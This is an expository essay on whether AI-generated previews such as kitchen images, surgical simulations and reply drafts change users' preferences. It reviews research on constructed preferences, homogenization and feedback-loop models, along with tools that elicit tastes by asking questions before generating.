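# Generative previews and the preferences of the people who see them

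## What generative previews are and what it means for one to change a preference

A generative preview is an image, a draft or a short set of options that an AI model makes for a person who has not yet settled what they want. Suppose a homeowner planning a new kitchen asks an image model for four pictures of how it could look, without mentioning colour. Among people generally, 50% favour white cabinets, 30% wood, 15% dark colours and 5% green. This homeowner slightly prefers green, meaning they would rank it first if shown equally good pictures of each option. All four pictures the model makes show white cabinets. The homeowner likes one, shows it to a builder and ends up with a white kitchen. The pictures may have changed what the homeowner wanted, or only what they picked. If their preference did change, whether anyone has reason to object is a separate question.

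The shares in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. In the US, the home-renovation website Houzz (2026) found that 29% of renovators with new cabinets chose wood, 28% white, 15% off-white and 6% green; a year earlier, white was ahead of wood. *Blue ousts green as the most popular kitchen colour, says Houzz* (kbbreview, 2026) reports that in Britain blue leads with 18%, followed by green with 17%, while white has 8%. Green is a minority taste in the US but close to the most common in Britain, so "majority taste" is only meaningful for a given population and date. Even then the term is loose, because no colour in either survey reaches half.

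### Previews in use

Homeowners already use models in this way. In June 2026, Houzz surveyed 3,149 US homeowners who were renovating and registered on its site. KBB's *Houzz Survey Finds AI Adoption Soars Among Construction and Design Pros* (2026) reports that 22% had used AI for their project, most often to get ideas (64%), visualize concepts (58%) or compare options (50%). People are still making up their minds at those stages. Someone who has already decided on green and types "green cabinets" gets an illustration of a settled preference, which falls outside the definition even though the software is the same.

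*Use AI to find exactly the right clothes, try on makeup* (Rincon, 2025) describes a Google tool for clothing called vision match. A shopper describes a garment, and the tool generates a few images of what it could look like, then lists similar products for sale. Google's *Try on styles with AI, jump on great prices and more* describes the same idea applied to whole outfits and rooms.

Drafts of text work as previews too. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) describes an experiment with a discussion tool that offered people ready-made replies in agreeing, neutral and disagreeing versions. About 64% of participants used it, and they chose the agreeing version more often when the topic was politics (51%) than when it was cats (43%). These figures don't show whether the replies expressed opinions people already held or gave them new ones.

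Previews matter most to the person looking at them when they show the result of surgery. Knoedler, Alfertshofer and colleagues (2024), in *Turn Your Vision into Reality*, built a simulator for rhinoplasty, the operation that reshapes the nose. They collected before-and-after photographs of 3,030 patients, used 2,575 pairs to train a generative adversarial network (two networks, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real photographs) and kept 455 pairs for validation. They then showed 101 people 30 cases each. Each case included the patient's "before" photograph, the real result and the simulated one, and viewers had to identify the simulation. They were right 52.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Knoedler and colleagues concede that the viewers were paid online participants with little reason to look hard, so the result may somewhat overstate how realistic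 the simulations are. More importantly, the developers say the images show average surgical outcomes and are not tailored to the individual, and a patient who cannot tell such an image from a photograph is unlikely to realize that it shows an average.

The study closest to the four-kitchens example was done in Naples. In *Text-Guided Inpainting for Aesthetic Prediction in Orthofacial Surgery*, Abbate, Carraturo and colleagues (2025) showed 89 patients awaiting jaw surgery four altered versions of their own profile. They made these with the image model DALL-E 2, using prompts that referred to the most attractive actors, the people with the most Instagram followers, the "sexiest" men or women, and runway models. Of the patients, 79% found the altered profiles more pleasing than the original. Surgeons preferred the altered profiles in 94% of their judgements and members of the public in 85%,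 so the patients liked the changes least. The researchers prompted for popular beauty, so the direction of the changes came from them as much as from the model. They also didn't record what the patients wanted beforehand, so the 79% shows how many approved of the pictures but not whether anyone's taste changed.

### Generators and recommenders

Before generative models, the software that most often put options in front of people was the recommender system, which picks films, songs or products for a user from a catalogue. It can offer only what the catalogue holds, and *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) gives this limit as a reason for building systems that make new items. A generator makes the options itself, which helps people who know what to ask for. One more sentence in the prompt will produce a green kitchen that no shop has photographed. A patient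 buyer who hasn't thought of a green kitchen can still come across one on the fortieth page of a catalogue, but with a generator that buyer will see one only if the generator happens to make it.

The picture a model makes depends on how it fills the gaps in a request. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for a robot relaxing under a tree, which leaves open the kind of tree and the colour of the robot. The model has to choose both, and the natural way is to go by what most people would want. In the kitchen case this is sensible, because a single white picture matches the taste of 50% of users, whereas a colour drawn in proportion to its popularity would match a random user's taste only 36.5% of the time. But white never matches the taste of the 5% who lean towards green.

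A model could ask about colour first. Park and colleagues analyse this option in a simplified setting with two groups of users, where every question takes the user some effort. When one group is small enough, asking nothing and serving the larger group can give the highest average benefit. The result depends on how much weight that effort is given. Using the sushi rankings of 5,000 people, they counted a question as about a third as bad as a wrong guess. They found that asking four of ten possible questions served the average user best, and that a designer who cared more about the worst-served users should ask nine or all ten.

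*A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) observes that the line between the two kinds of system is less sharp than it used to be. Google's vision match combines them by generating a dress and then searching a catalogue for the most similar ones. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that mixed systems have their own fault: they can present items that do not exist, so a buyer may come to want a cabinet that nobody makes.

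### Modes, anchors and constructed preferences

The mode of a distribution is its most probable output, which for the kitchens is white. A model is mode-seeking if it tends to produce the most probable outputs more often than they occur in the population or data it is modelling, for instance if 80 of every 100 kitchens it draws are white when 50 would match people's tastes. A set of four white kitchens does not prove that a model is mode-seeking, because a model that drew colours exactly in proportion to their popularity would still produce such a set about one time in sixteen. It would also leave a rare choice like green out of a set of four 81% of the time.

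Whether a narrow set matters depends on the preferences a person already has. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviewed two decades of experiments that count against economists' traditional assumption that people already have a complete ranking of the options and choose whatever ranks highest. He concluded that people often construct a preference while answering or choosing. The way the options appear can influence a preference constructed this way.

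The best-known evidence comes from gambles, and Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic collected some of it on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. People split about evenly when they chose between the bets. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, about 88% put the higher price on the bet with the big prize, including 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet. Most people who chose the safer bet therefore ranked the two bets in opposite orders, depending on the question.

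Slovic explains part of this by anchoring, the influence of a value or example seen first on a later judgement. People setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the odds, but the adjustment is rough, so the starting point still influences the price. The first white kitchen may also act as an anchor, but it is a picture rather than a number, so experiments on prices cannot settle whether it does.

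The finding held up well. Economists who tried to eliminate these reversals mostly failed, and those who succeeded did so in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People choosing a new kitchen or nose surgery have none of these. Slovic names homes and surgical treatments among the important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices for which people have no "master list" to read from. By the time Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) collected the research in *The Construction of Preference*, the idea had spread to law, marketing, philosophy and environmental policy. This does not mean that every preference is constructed, and four pictures are unlikely to change the preference of someone who has wanted a green kitchen since childhood.

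### Four changes that look alike

From outside, all anyone sees is that a person who leaned toward green bought white. At least four different changes could lie behind that.

In the simplest case, what changes is the person's choice. A homeowner who wanted a green kitchen might pick the best of the other designs because no green one was on offer, or because they were in a hurry. The range of designs in a set can also affect the choice. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. People picked one of the two central designs 56% of the time when the posters varied widely in style and 34% of the time when they were all similar. Chance would give 25%. The 34% may be too low, because the similar sets contained other posters at the centre of the scale that the count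 seems to have left out. The posters were also handmade, for the sake of control. Even at face value, the result only concerns what people pick from a grid. The study didn't measure their taste before and after, and the same people might have chosen quite differently from another grid a minute later.

A preview can also change what a person expects to be possible. The homeowner may conclude from four white kitchens that green cabinets would not suit a room like theirs. In medicine, previews more often make people too optimistic. *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance Between Real and AI‐Generated Orthodontic Treatment* found that viewers rated generated pictures of treatment results as more attractive than real ones. The generated results are not limited by bone, gums and the need for a working bite, as an orthodontist's are. Colceriu, Ifteni and colleagues (2026), in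 *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Facial Aesthetic Surgery*, cite a simulation of lip lifts in four patients that came within about 1.2 millimetres of the actual results, yet the researchers still worried about unrealistic expectations. A patient who sees such a preview may still want the same result as before but be wrong about whether it is achievable.

Previews can also change what people believe about others. A homeowner who sees four white kitchens may conclude that everyone has one, and choose white because they hope to sell in five years, even though they still like green more. Better information about local buyers would change the decision back.

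A preference has changed when none of these explains the purchase. The homeowner now ranks white above green, and would still do so with a good green picture next to the white one, at the same price, knowing that both are feasible and what the neighbours like. A purchase record can never establish all of this. Previews may also leave a preference unchanged but make it easier to convey. In the review *Patient Perspective on Preoperative Simulation in Plastic Surgery*, 84% of patients said that simulation had helped them express their aesthetic goals.

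### The claim as a chain

The worry that previews pull people toward majority taste is really four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. **The options are narrow.** The model shows a smaller range than people's tastes would call for. This fails if the model varies its pictures enough, or asks about colour before drawing anything.
2. **Seeing them changes what the person wants.** This fails if the homeowner takes a white kitchen and goes on preferring green, or if the pictures only bring out a liking for white that was there already.
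3. **The change runs toward the majority.** People can react against what they see. Four white kitchens might make a green-leaning homeowner surer of green, and a set of unusual pictures could pull someone away from white.
4. **It lasts.** Simon and colleagues (2008) concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand, without binding themselves in later ones. If so, the homeowner's new liking for white may fade within weeks. The cabinets will not, and for a purchase that people make once in twenty years a brief change at the wrong moment is enough to decide the outcome.

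Evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. People's tastes may stay the same even if a model shows them only white kitchens, and may shift even if it shows them a wide range. Changes in individuals also don't translate simply into a change in the population. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 kitchen buyers prefer white and 50 lean toward green. If all 50 came to prefer white, the white share would rise from 50% to 55%, which researchers might attribute to fashion, but nobody would lean toward green any more.

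The ethical question is separate from all four links. Even if every link holds, the homeowner may have known that the pictures leaned toward common tastes, thought it over and been glad to end up liking white. In that case it is far from obvious that anyone failed to respect their autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own motives and reasons. And even if every link fails and buyers' tastes stay the same, they would still have a complaint if a cabinet maker with a warehouse full of white doors had set up the tool to steer them toward those doors.

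## The view that previews pull people toward majority taste

Some researchers think AI models are already making their users more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) give the fullest statement of this view in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lead people to write, form opinions and reason in the same ways. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) make a related case about pictures in *Position*. Developers use "alignment" to mean adjusting a model to fit human preferences. Guo and colleagues describe a "reversed alignment", in which the people who use an image model come to fit the collective preference its developers built into it.

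Applied to someone planning a kitchen, the argument runs as follows.

1. People who ask for a preview leave most of what they want unsaid, often because they haven't decided.
2. The model fills the gaps with whatever was common in its training data or pleased most raters.
3. Most people accept a result that is good enough and don't spend effort correcting it.
4. What people see and accept affects what they go on to want.
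5. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so these small changes point the same way and don't cancel out.
6. The results go back into the world, where other people see them and developers train the next models on them.
7. Therefore people's preferences move toward the models' typical output, and the differences between people shrink.

Sourati and colleagues base the second premise on how developers build language models. A model learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text, so common patterns influence it more than rare ones. Developers then train it to give answers that human raters like, which reduces variety further. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies that found model outputs less varied than the data behind them. With pictures, some of the variety disappears before training starts. Guo and colleagues give the example of HPSv3, an image-scoring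 program that developers can use to train image models. Its makers trained it only on pairs of pictures for which the raters' verdict was more than 95% certain, which excludes the cases where tastes differ. HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI pictures can get 10 to 15.

The fourth premise matters most, because without it the argument shows only that people's kitchens become more alike, not that their tastes do. Sourati and colleagues support it partly by analogy. When people recall an event together, they tend to remember the details someone mentioned and forget the rest. A model that makes the same suggestions to millions of people could have this effect on a much larger scale. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated assistant shifted their own opinions. In a draft posted in 2025 under the same title, they add that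 a system shared by the whole world may prevent differences from developing. This worry fits previews well, since their users are still undecided.

One objection is that schools, books and search engines also made people more alike, yet variety survived. Sourati and colleagues reply that people had to absorb what those sources taught and adapt it for their own use, whereas a language model delivers finished reasoning and wording. Similarly, readers of a kitchen magazine must imagine an idea in their own room, while an image model shows them their room already done.

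The models' typical output may not be what most people like. Sourati and colleagues call the centre that models pull toward "historically uneven", because it reflects the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated people. A model that learned mostly from American photographs could show white kitchens to British buyers, who more often choose blue or green, and so pull them away from the majority taste of their own country.

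Sourati and colleagues concede that some standardization is useful, for example because it makes communication easier. They also concede that nobody has followed users long enough to know whether the effects last. The evidence on convergence is mixed too. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that AI agents choosing for people made less distinctive choices than the people themselves, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers' submissions became more alike in syntax without a comparable change in meaning. Three mathematical models show what must be true for the argument to hold.

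### Settling for the default

In the first model, outputs bunch together even though nobody's taste changes and the AI has no faults. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, represent each user's taste as a number θ, which could stand for how bold a kitchen they like. Across the population these numbers follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The AI knows the curve but not where a particular user falls on it. The user decides how precisely to describe their taste, and the AI combines the description with what it knows about people in general:

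output = (σ² × s + v × μ) / (σ² + v)

Here s is the taste that the AI gathers from the description, and v is the variance of the error in it. A user who says nothing has an infinite v and gets μ, the default. A perfect description has v = 0 and produces exactly θ. Precision takes effort, so each user chooses v to minimize

(expected squared distance between output and taste) + λ × ½ ln(1 + σ²/v)

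The second term is the effort of communicating. The logarithm measures how much information the user conveys, and λ sets how much effort conveying it takes. A user can also do the whole job without the AI, which takes a fixed effort Γ and gives them exactly what they want.

Users then fall into three groups. Those near the average take the default without saying anything, those further out describe what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes do the work themselves. If λ equals the variance of tastes and everyone has to use the AI, the cut-off for taking the default is 0.87 standard deviations from the average, so about 61% of users take it.

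Castro and colleagues find that people with what they call "slight preferences" lose the most. A user at the exact average loses nothing by accepting the default, and one with very unusual tastes has good reason to explain them. People in between would like something a bit different, but not enough to write another paragraph about it. The homeowner who leans toward green and finds white acceptable is probably one of them. Even users who describe their taste usually get a result somewhat closer to the average, because the AI hedges against misunderstanding them. Castro and colleagues prove that when everyone uses the AI, outputs vary less than tastes do, and that the gap widens as tastes become harder to describe. Park and colleagues conclude from their own model that outputs become alike in exactly the features that users leave unspecified.

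Castro and colleagues then suppose that developers train each new AI on the outputs of the previous one. In their simulations, if everyone has to use the AI, variety drops sharply in the first round, recovers a little as users work harder to correct the narrower AI, and then keeps falling. They call this a "death spiral". As variety falls, outputs also gather around a few points away from the average. So many of the training outputs lie at these points that the AI treats a detailed request as a sign that the user's taste matches the nearest one. A person who carefully describes a kitchen in an unusual grey-green might get the standard green one.

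Castro and colleagues prove that the spiral cannot permanently eliminate variety when users can do the job themselves. Variety either stays above some floor or keeps rising and falling. As the AI's range narrows, people with unusual tastes stop using it and do the work by hand, and that work enters the next round of training data. The AI then serves them better, and they come back. This is less likely to preserve variety in pictures, because few people can draw a realistic kitchen. Castro and colleagues list image generation among the tasks most at risk, and they recommend making it easier for people to tell the AI what they want.

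The default can also differ from users' average taste. Everyone who accepts it gets a result with that error, while those who describe their taste partly correct it. A small error barely changes average satisfaction, because about as many people gain from it as lose. A developer who tracked only satisfaction could therefore miss a bias that was changing what millions of people produced.

This model supports the argument about outputs but not the fourth premise, because a homeowner who accepts a white kitchen still prefers green. It also assumes that users know their own taste and can predict what the AI will make of it, which poorly describes people who are still deciding. They can tell the AI even less, so they would be more likely to accept the default. But if they have no settled taste yet, the default can't fall short of it.

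### Learning to like what one sees

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, let tastes change. Their subject is the recommender system. A person's preferences are a list of numbers w, one for each feature that items can have, and each item has a similar list q. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives w·q, which measures how much the person likes the item. After each recommendation, the preferences change to

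w + c × (w·q) × q

and the model then rescales the new list so that its overall length stays at 1. The step size c sets how much one item matters. People move toward an item in proportion to how much they enjoy it, and if they dislike it (w·q is negative), they move away.

Suppose the homeowner's preferences are 0.6 for white and 0.8 for green, and a system shows them only white kitchens. With a step size of 0.1, each picture raises the white number by 10 percent before rescaling. After three pictures, green is still slightly ahead. After the fourth, white leads by 0.74 to 0.67. The starting numbers and step size are invented, and a smaller step would require more pictures, but the direction of the shift doesn't depend on them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a system keeps showing a person one item they like at all, their preferences converge completely on that item.

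The person's ratings rise as this happens. The homeowner's liking for white kitchens goes from 0.6 to 0.74 over the four pictures, and a company that judged its system by ratings would think it was learning the customer's taste. Dean and Morgenstern show that this crude policy loses very little in ratings. However long it runs, its total shortfall against a perfect recommender stays below a fixed limit.

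The same rule works against convergence when people dislike what they see. A homeowner who slightly dislikes white at first will end up hating it. Hązła and colleagues, who first proposed the rule, found that a population splits into two opposed camps when everyone sees the same content. The model therefore predicts a move toward the typical option only if nearly everyone already likes it a little. This is plausible for white kitchens, which few people find offensive, but much less so for political opinions.

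Personalized recommendations can instead split a population into several clusters, which need not lie near the majority. If each person keeps getting the item closest to their taste, people gather around the available items and the tastes in between disappear, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". An image model could in principle avoid this by making a separate picture for every taste, but a model that draws only a handful of styles has the same effect as a small catalogue.

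Dean and Morgenstern also look for a way to leave people's preferences unchanged. A random mix of items can do this better than always showing the closest match, which pulls people toward it if it differs from their taste. The mix has to centre on the taste the person started with. Someone whose favourite green lies midway between mint and olive will roughly keep that preference if the system shows the two equally often. A varied mix centred elsewhere, such as one of white, wood and green kitchens, would pull this person away from green. The system also has to work out the original preference from ratings that change as it asks, and the mathematical guarantee requires each item to influence the person less than the one before.

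All of this depends on the update rule, which Dean and Morgenstern assume but do not test on people. They mention evidence that users soon tire of very similar recommendations. Boredom would push preferences away from a repeated item, even one the person had liked at first.

### When the model and its users change together

The third model combines changing tastes with retraining. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a loop. In each round, an AI model shows users K samples and the users pick one. Developers then retrain the model on the picks, and the users' preferences drift toward what the new model produces.

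First, users with preferences w choose among the samples. If φ(x) is the list of features of sample x, the value of x to them is w·φ(x), and the probability that they pick it is

exp(τ × w·φ(x)) / (the sum of the same expression over all K samples)

The number τ is the sharpness of choice. At zero, people pick at random, and at high values they almost always pick the sample they like best.

Second, the model retrains. If pₜ(x) is the share of x in its output in round t, the new share is

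pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × pₜ(x) × H(x)

H(x) is how often x appears among the picks divided by how often it appears in the model's output. With K = 2, it is the average of 2exp(τ × w·φ(x)) / [exp(τ × w·φ(x)) + exp(τ × w·φ(y))] over the outputs y that could appear beside x. The reference data p_ref is a fixed collection, such as photographs of real kitchens, and η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks.

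Third, preferences drift:

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β) × wₜ + β × (average features of the new output)

In each round, preferences move a fraction β (the drift rate) of the way to the model's average output. Wei and colleagues also cap the length of w at 1, which doesn't affect the example below.

In this example, a model makes 60% white kitchens and 40% green ones, and the two styles have no features in common (they are orthogonal). The users like both equally, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.5. They see two pictures at a time, the sharpness is 1, the drift rate is 0.1, and developers train the model only on the pictures users pick.

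In round one, the users favour neither style, so 60% of their picks are white and the model doesn't change. But exposure alone moves their weight on white a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes the weights 0.51 and 0.49. In round two, 36% of pairs contain two white kitchens and 48% contain one of each style. The users now pick white from a mixed pair with a probability of about 0.505, so the white share rises to 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.505, or about 0.6024.

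The change is tiny, but it compounds. Repeating the steps brings the white share to about 69% in round ten and 92% in round twenty, when the users' weights are about 0.75 and 0.25. With a drift rate of zero, the shares would have stayed at 60% and 40%.

In this loop, an early lead in the model's output can overturn a weak majority taste but not a strong one. If users begin with weights of 0.48 for white and 0.52 for green, they pick green slightly more often in the first two rounds, but the drift toward white outweighs this. After round two their weights are about 0.502 for white and 0.498 for green, and white then takes over. If they begin with 0.3 for white and 0.7 for green, their taste for green survives and green takes over the model instead.

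Wei and colleagues call the general pattern "winner lock-in". Their theorem concerns training on picks alone. If one item already has a large enough share of the output, and preferences are already close enough to its features, then the combined share of all other items shrinks toward zero at a steady rate or faster, and preferences converge on the winner. The theorem covers only starting points near that end state. For two orthogonal styles with the numbers above, the leading style must start with more than 95% of the output. The run from 60% to 92% follows from the equations in this simple case, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem therefore gives little support to the broader claim that any small advantage will grow until one item dominates.

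Mixing in reference data changes the outcome. Wei and colleagues prove that if the picks make up a small enough fraction of the training data, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. With a sharpness of 1, the proof requires the picks to be less than 0.3% of the data, but much less reference data was enough in their experiments. They used an image model that generates ten kinds of object and a simulated user who initially wanted only airplanes. When they trained on picks alone, airplanes went from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When 90% of the training data was real photographs, all ten kinds kept roughly equal shares.

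These experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes. The simulated user wanted airplanes from the beginning and drifted by only 1% a round, so the experiments mostly show a model adapting to an existing taste. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between training mixtures to the amount of reference data, not to changes in preference.

Reference data also preserves the variety of the pictures but not users' original tastes. Once preferences stop changing, they match the average output, whatever they were at the start. If the reference photographs are half white and half green, a user who loved green at first ends up indifferent between the two. The developers who choose the photographs would in effect choose users' tastes too.

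Wei and colleagues set the drift rate by hand, without measurements of people to base it on. Under their rule, a person who dislikes white kitchens and keeps seeing them comes to dislike them less, whereas under Dean and Morgenstern's rule that person comes to dislike them more. Experiments could test which of these happens.

The main analysis also uses one set of preferences for the whole population, so it cannot show people becoming more like each other. Wei and colleagues sketch an extension with several groups of users who share one model. If all groups drift at the same rate, the distance between any two of them shrinks by that rate every round. At a rate of 0.1, the distance halves about every seven rounds, regardless of what the pictures look like or how people choose among them.

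## The view that previews help people find out what they want

None of these three models allows for people learning about themselves. But a homeowner who ends up wanting white might never have looked closely at a white kitchen before. They might have leaned toward green because they once saw a nice green kitchen, then learned from four good pictures that they like white more. On this account, the pictures gave them information about a taste they already had.

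People often don't know whether they like something until they try it. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) write in *Preference Discovery* that one of them expected to dislike celeriac, tried it a few years ago and now enjoys it. Trying a vegetable costs little, but few people can try a kitchen without buying it. A generated picture gives them part of that trial in seconds. Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, quote a user who hadn't thought about lighting, "but seeing the options, I definitely had a preference".

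A picture only shows how a kitchen would look, though, not whether its owner will be tired of the colour after five years. Delaney and colleagues cite research in which people predicted their own enjoyment fairly well when an experience was familiar and immediate. They also cite work that found systematic errors in people's forecasts of their happiness.

### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott named this idea the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's summary in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), each person has coherent preferences but doesn't always act on them. Biases can influence people when a task is unfamiliar, but with enough experience and enough at stake, they come to make choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences.

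If people construct their preferences, as Slovic argued, they may have no existing preferences for previews to reveal, and the first pictures they see can have a lasting effect on what they prefer. If previews instead help people discover preferences they already have, a homeowner's rankings of kitchens should change at first and then settle, and the final rankings should be the same whichever kitchens came first.

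The fact that people's preferences settle doesn't show whether they discovered those preferences or constructed them. In the six experiments of *Coherent arbitrariness*, arbitrary numbers, sometimes taken from a participant's social security number, strongly influenced how much people valued familiar products. Their later valuations were consistent with the first, so they seemed to have had stable preferences all along. The influence did not fade as people gained experience with a product. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when a type of product is new to them, and that these preferences become stable with experience. They tested this on 84 students using unpleasant noises, for which nobody has an established taste. Preferences stabilized fastest among students who had to make real trade-offs, such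 as accepting a louder noise for more money. If the same is true of kitchens, seeing previews of four similar white ones would do little to develop a homeowner's taste in colour.

The hypothesis has done poorly in experiments on money. Sugden recalls that when he and his colleagues let people repeat choices for real money, sometimes in a market, people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, manipulated the prices people expected in an experimental market. This changed how much people valued the goods, and some of the effect persisted despite experience. But prices are a hard test for discovery, because people have to translate a liking into dollars, whereas they only have to look at two kitchens to choose between them. *The Synthesis of Preference* also warns that laboratory experiments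 may overstate how often people construct preferences, and argues that many real-world preferences are inherent or stable.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected, more basically, that Plott's approach uses psychology to explain only people's mistakes, as if good choices needed no explanation. He compared this to studying eyesight. Blur is one of the cues people use to judge distance, and it helps them judge accurately in clear air but makes them overestimate distances in fog. Comparing a kitchen with the last one they saw could likewise help people recognize what they like in some cases and mislead them in others.

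### Tools that help people find a taste

Wen and colleagues built a tool, Adaptive Prompt Elicitation, that asks questions with pictures before it makes the final image. The user types a short request. A language model then lists features that the request leaves open, suggests possible answers for each and estimates how likely the user is to want each answer. The tool asks the question with the highest score:

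importance of the feature × (−Σ p log p)

Here p is the estimated probability of each answer, and the part in brackets, the entropy, measures how uncertain the model is. With the kitchen shares of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, colour has an entropy of about 1.65 bits. A feature on which 99% of people agree has one of about 0.08 bits, so the tool would ask about colour first if both mattered equally. The tool shows one picture for each answer and keeps the pictures otherwise as similar as it can. The user clicks on one or types something else under "Other", and the tool adds the answer to a list the user can edit.

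The probabilities come from the language model, not from a survey. If the model wrongly estimated that 95% of people wanted white and 5% wanted green, colour would score only 0.29 bits, and the tool might never include a question about it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may have cultural and aesthetic biases.

They tested the tool on 128 people. Half used it and half wrote their own prompts. Each person had up to 15 minutes for a task such as designing a room or a logo. Participants then rated how well the system had helped them get what they had in mind, on four scales of up to 7 points each. The average total was 21.84 with the tool, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 without it. Users of the tool also needed fewer rounds of image generation, 4.88 compared with 8.06, and did not report significantly more effort.

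These results show that people were happier with their pictures, but not that they discovered a taste they already had. Nobody recorded what participants wanted beforehand, and someone who had picked up a new taste from the questions would also say that the picture matched it. One participant began with a 21-word request for a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. Six rounds later, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and lighting strips under the furniture. Wen and colleagues interpret this as discovery, but the participant may just have accepted suggestions. People chose "Other" in only 4.59% of answers, either because the options covered most tastes or, as the researchers note, because typing took more effort. The researchers call their evidence of discovery anecdotal and say that their method assumes people already have preferences.

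The tool does get closer to a fixed target. In another test, Wen and colleagues gave each simulated user a description of the picture it wanted. For interior design, a measure of similarity to the target rose from 0.36 with the original prompts to 0.67 with the tool. Rewriting the prompts automatically, without asking the users any questions, achieved 0.62, so the questions added little in that category.

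In *POET*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to widen the range of pictures instead. Their tool makes ten pictures from a prompt and looks for words that describe what they have in common. A language model then rewrites the prompt to vary those features. For "an ancient artist", the original pictures all showed an old bearded man, and the rewritten prompts included a young Egyptian woman.

Han and colleagues recruited 28 people at US colleges and compared POET with an ordinary image model. On a 7-point scale, participants rated pairs of POET's pictures as 2.28 points more different from each other for video game characters and about 3 points more different for apartment interiors. They then used both systems to make pictures. With POET they needed 0.86 fewer rounds, though the evidence for this difference is weak, and were 0.6 points more satisfied on a 7-point scale. Another version of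 POET also learned from people's favourite and least favourite pictures. People using it needed 1.35 fewer rounds and were 0.65 points more satisfied than with an ordinary model that learned in the same way.

The participants' comments fit the discovery view better than the scores do. Many began out of curiosity, without clear criteria, and later asked for something specific, such as a "cozy" style or a particular breed of dog. Some still favored common tastes after seeing a wider range. One participant preferred male-looking superheroes because she thought they would appeal to more people, and several liked Western minimalist interiors. But the interior task was to design an apartment that would attract tenants, so those choices are weak evidence of what participants would want for their own rooms.

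### When to ask and when to guess

Asking nothing can serve the average user best, as Park and colleagues found, and their model shows when that happens. Two groups of users have opposite tastes on n features, and each user departs from their group's taste on any feature with probability p. The AI asks about k features and guesses the rest. If it makes B wrong guesses, the user's benefit is

n − c × k − B

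where c is the cost of answering a question, measured in wrong guesses.

Suppose a request leaves ten details of a kitchen open. 90% of users prefer the traditional style and 10% prefer the modern one, but each user wants the other style for 5% of details. If the AI asks nothing, its best guess is traditional for all ten. It then gets 9.5 details right on average for traditional users and 0.5 for modern users, for an overall average of 8.6. If the AI asks about one detail and uses the answer to guess the other nine, it gets about 9.1 right for both groups. If answering the question bothers users as much as one wrong detail, the net benefit is 8.1 for both groups, which is below 8.6, so asking nothing is better on average. If it bothers them only 0.3 times as much, the net benefit is 8.8 and asking is better.

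The AI in this example has no bias and has completely accurate information about what people like, yet its guesses still favour the majority on everything the user leaves unsaid. Questions that take little effort to answer are therefore valuable, and clicking on a picture takes less effort than writing a paragraph. A good question can also help someone who couldn't describe their taste. Park and colleagues give the example of a tourist who doesn't know a city and so can't say what type of visitor she is, but can say which of two places she would rather see. A designer who wants to avoid very bad results can also have the AI mix the two styles, so that fewer people get a kitchen that is wrong in every detail.

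This analysis treats tastes as fixed, so an answer can only reveal a preference. If the question changes what the tourist wants, the calculation no longer measures whether asking was good for her.

### Learning one person's preferences

People have fewer questions to answer when a model is already fitted to their taste. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should train models on individual preferences. Developers usually pool many people's ratings, which suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained on the pooled ratings will favour directness for everyone. A person with minority tastes in formality, length and style gets a poor match on all three.

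Pooling also treats disagreement between raters as noise, although it often reflects real differences in taste. Gârbacea cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't apply directly to training AI models, as Gârbacea acknowledges, but it supports the point that every way of pooling preferences involves a value judgement. Personalized language models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a set of tests for personalization. A model could keep a record of a user's past choices or train a small set of extra parameters for each user. An image model with a record of a homeowner's green sofa and green tiles could then include a green kitchen among the first four images.

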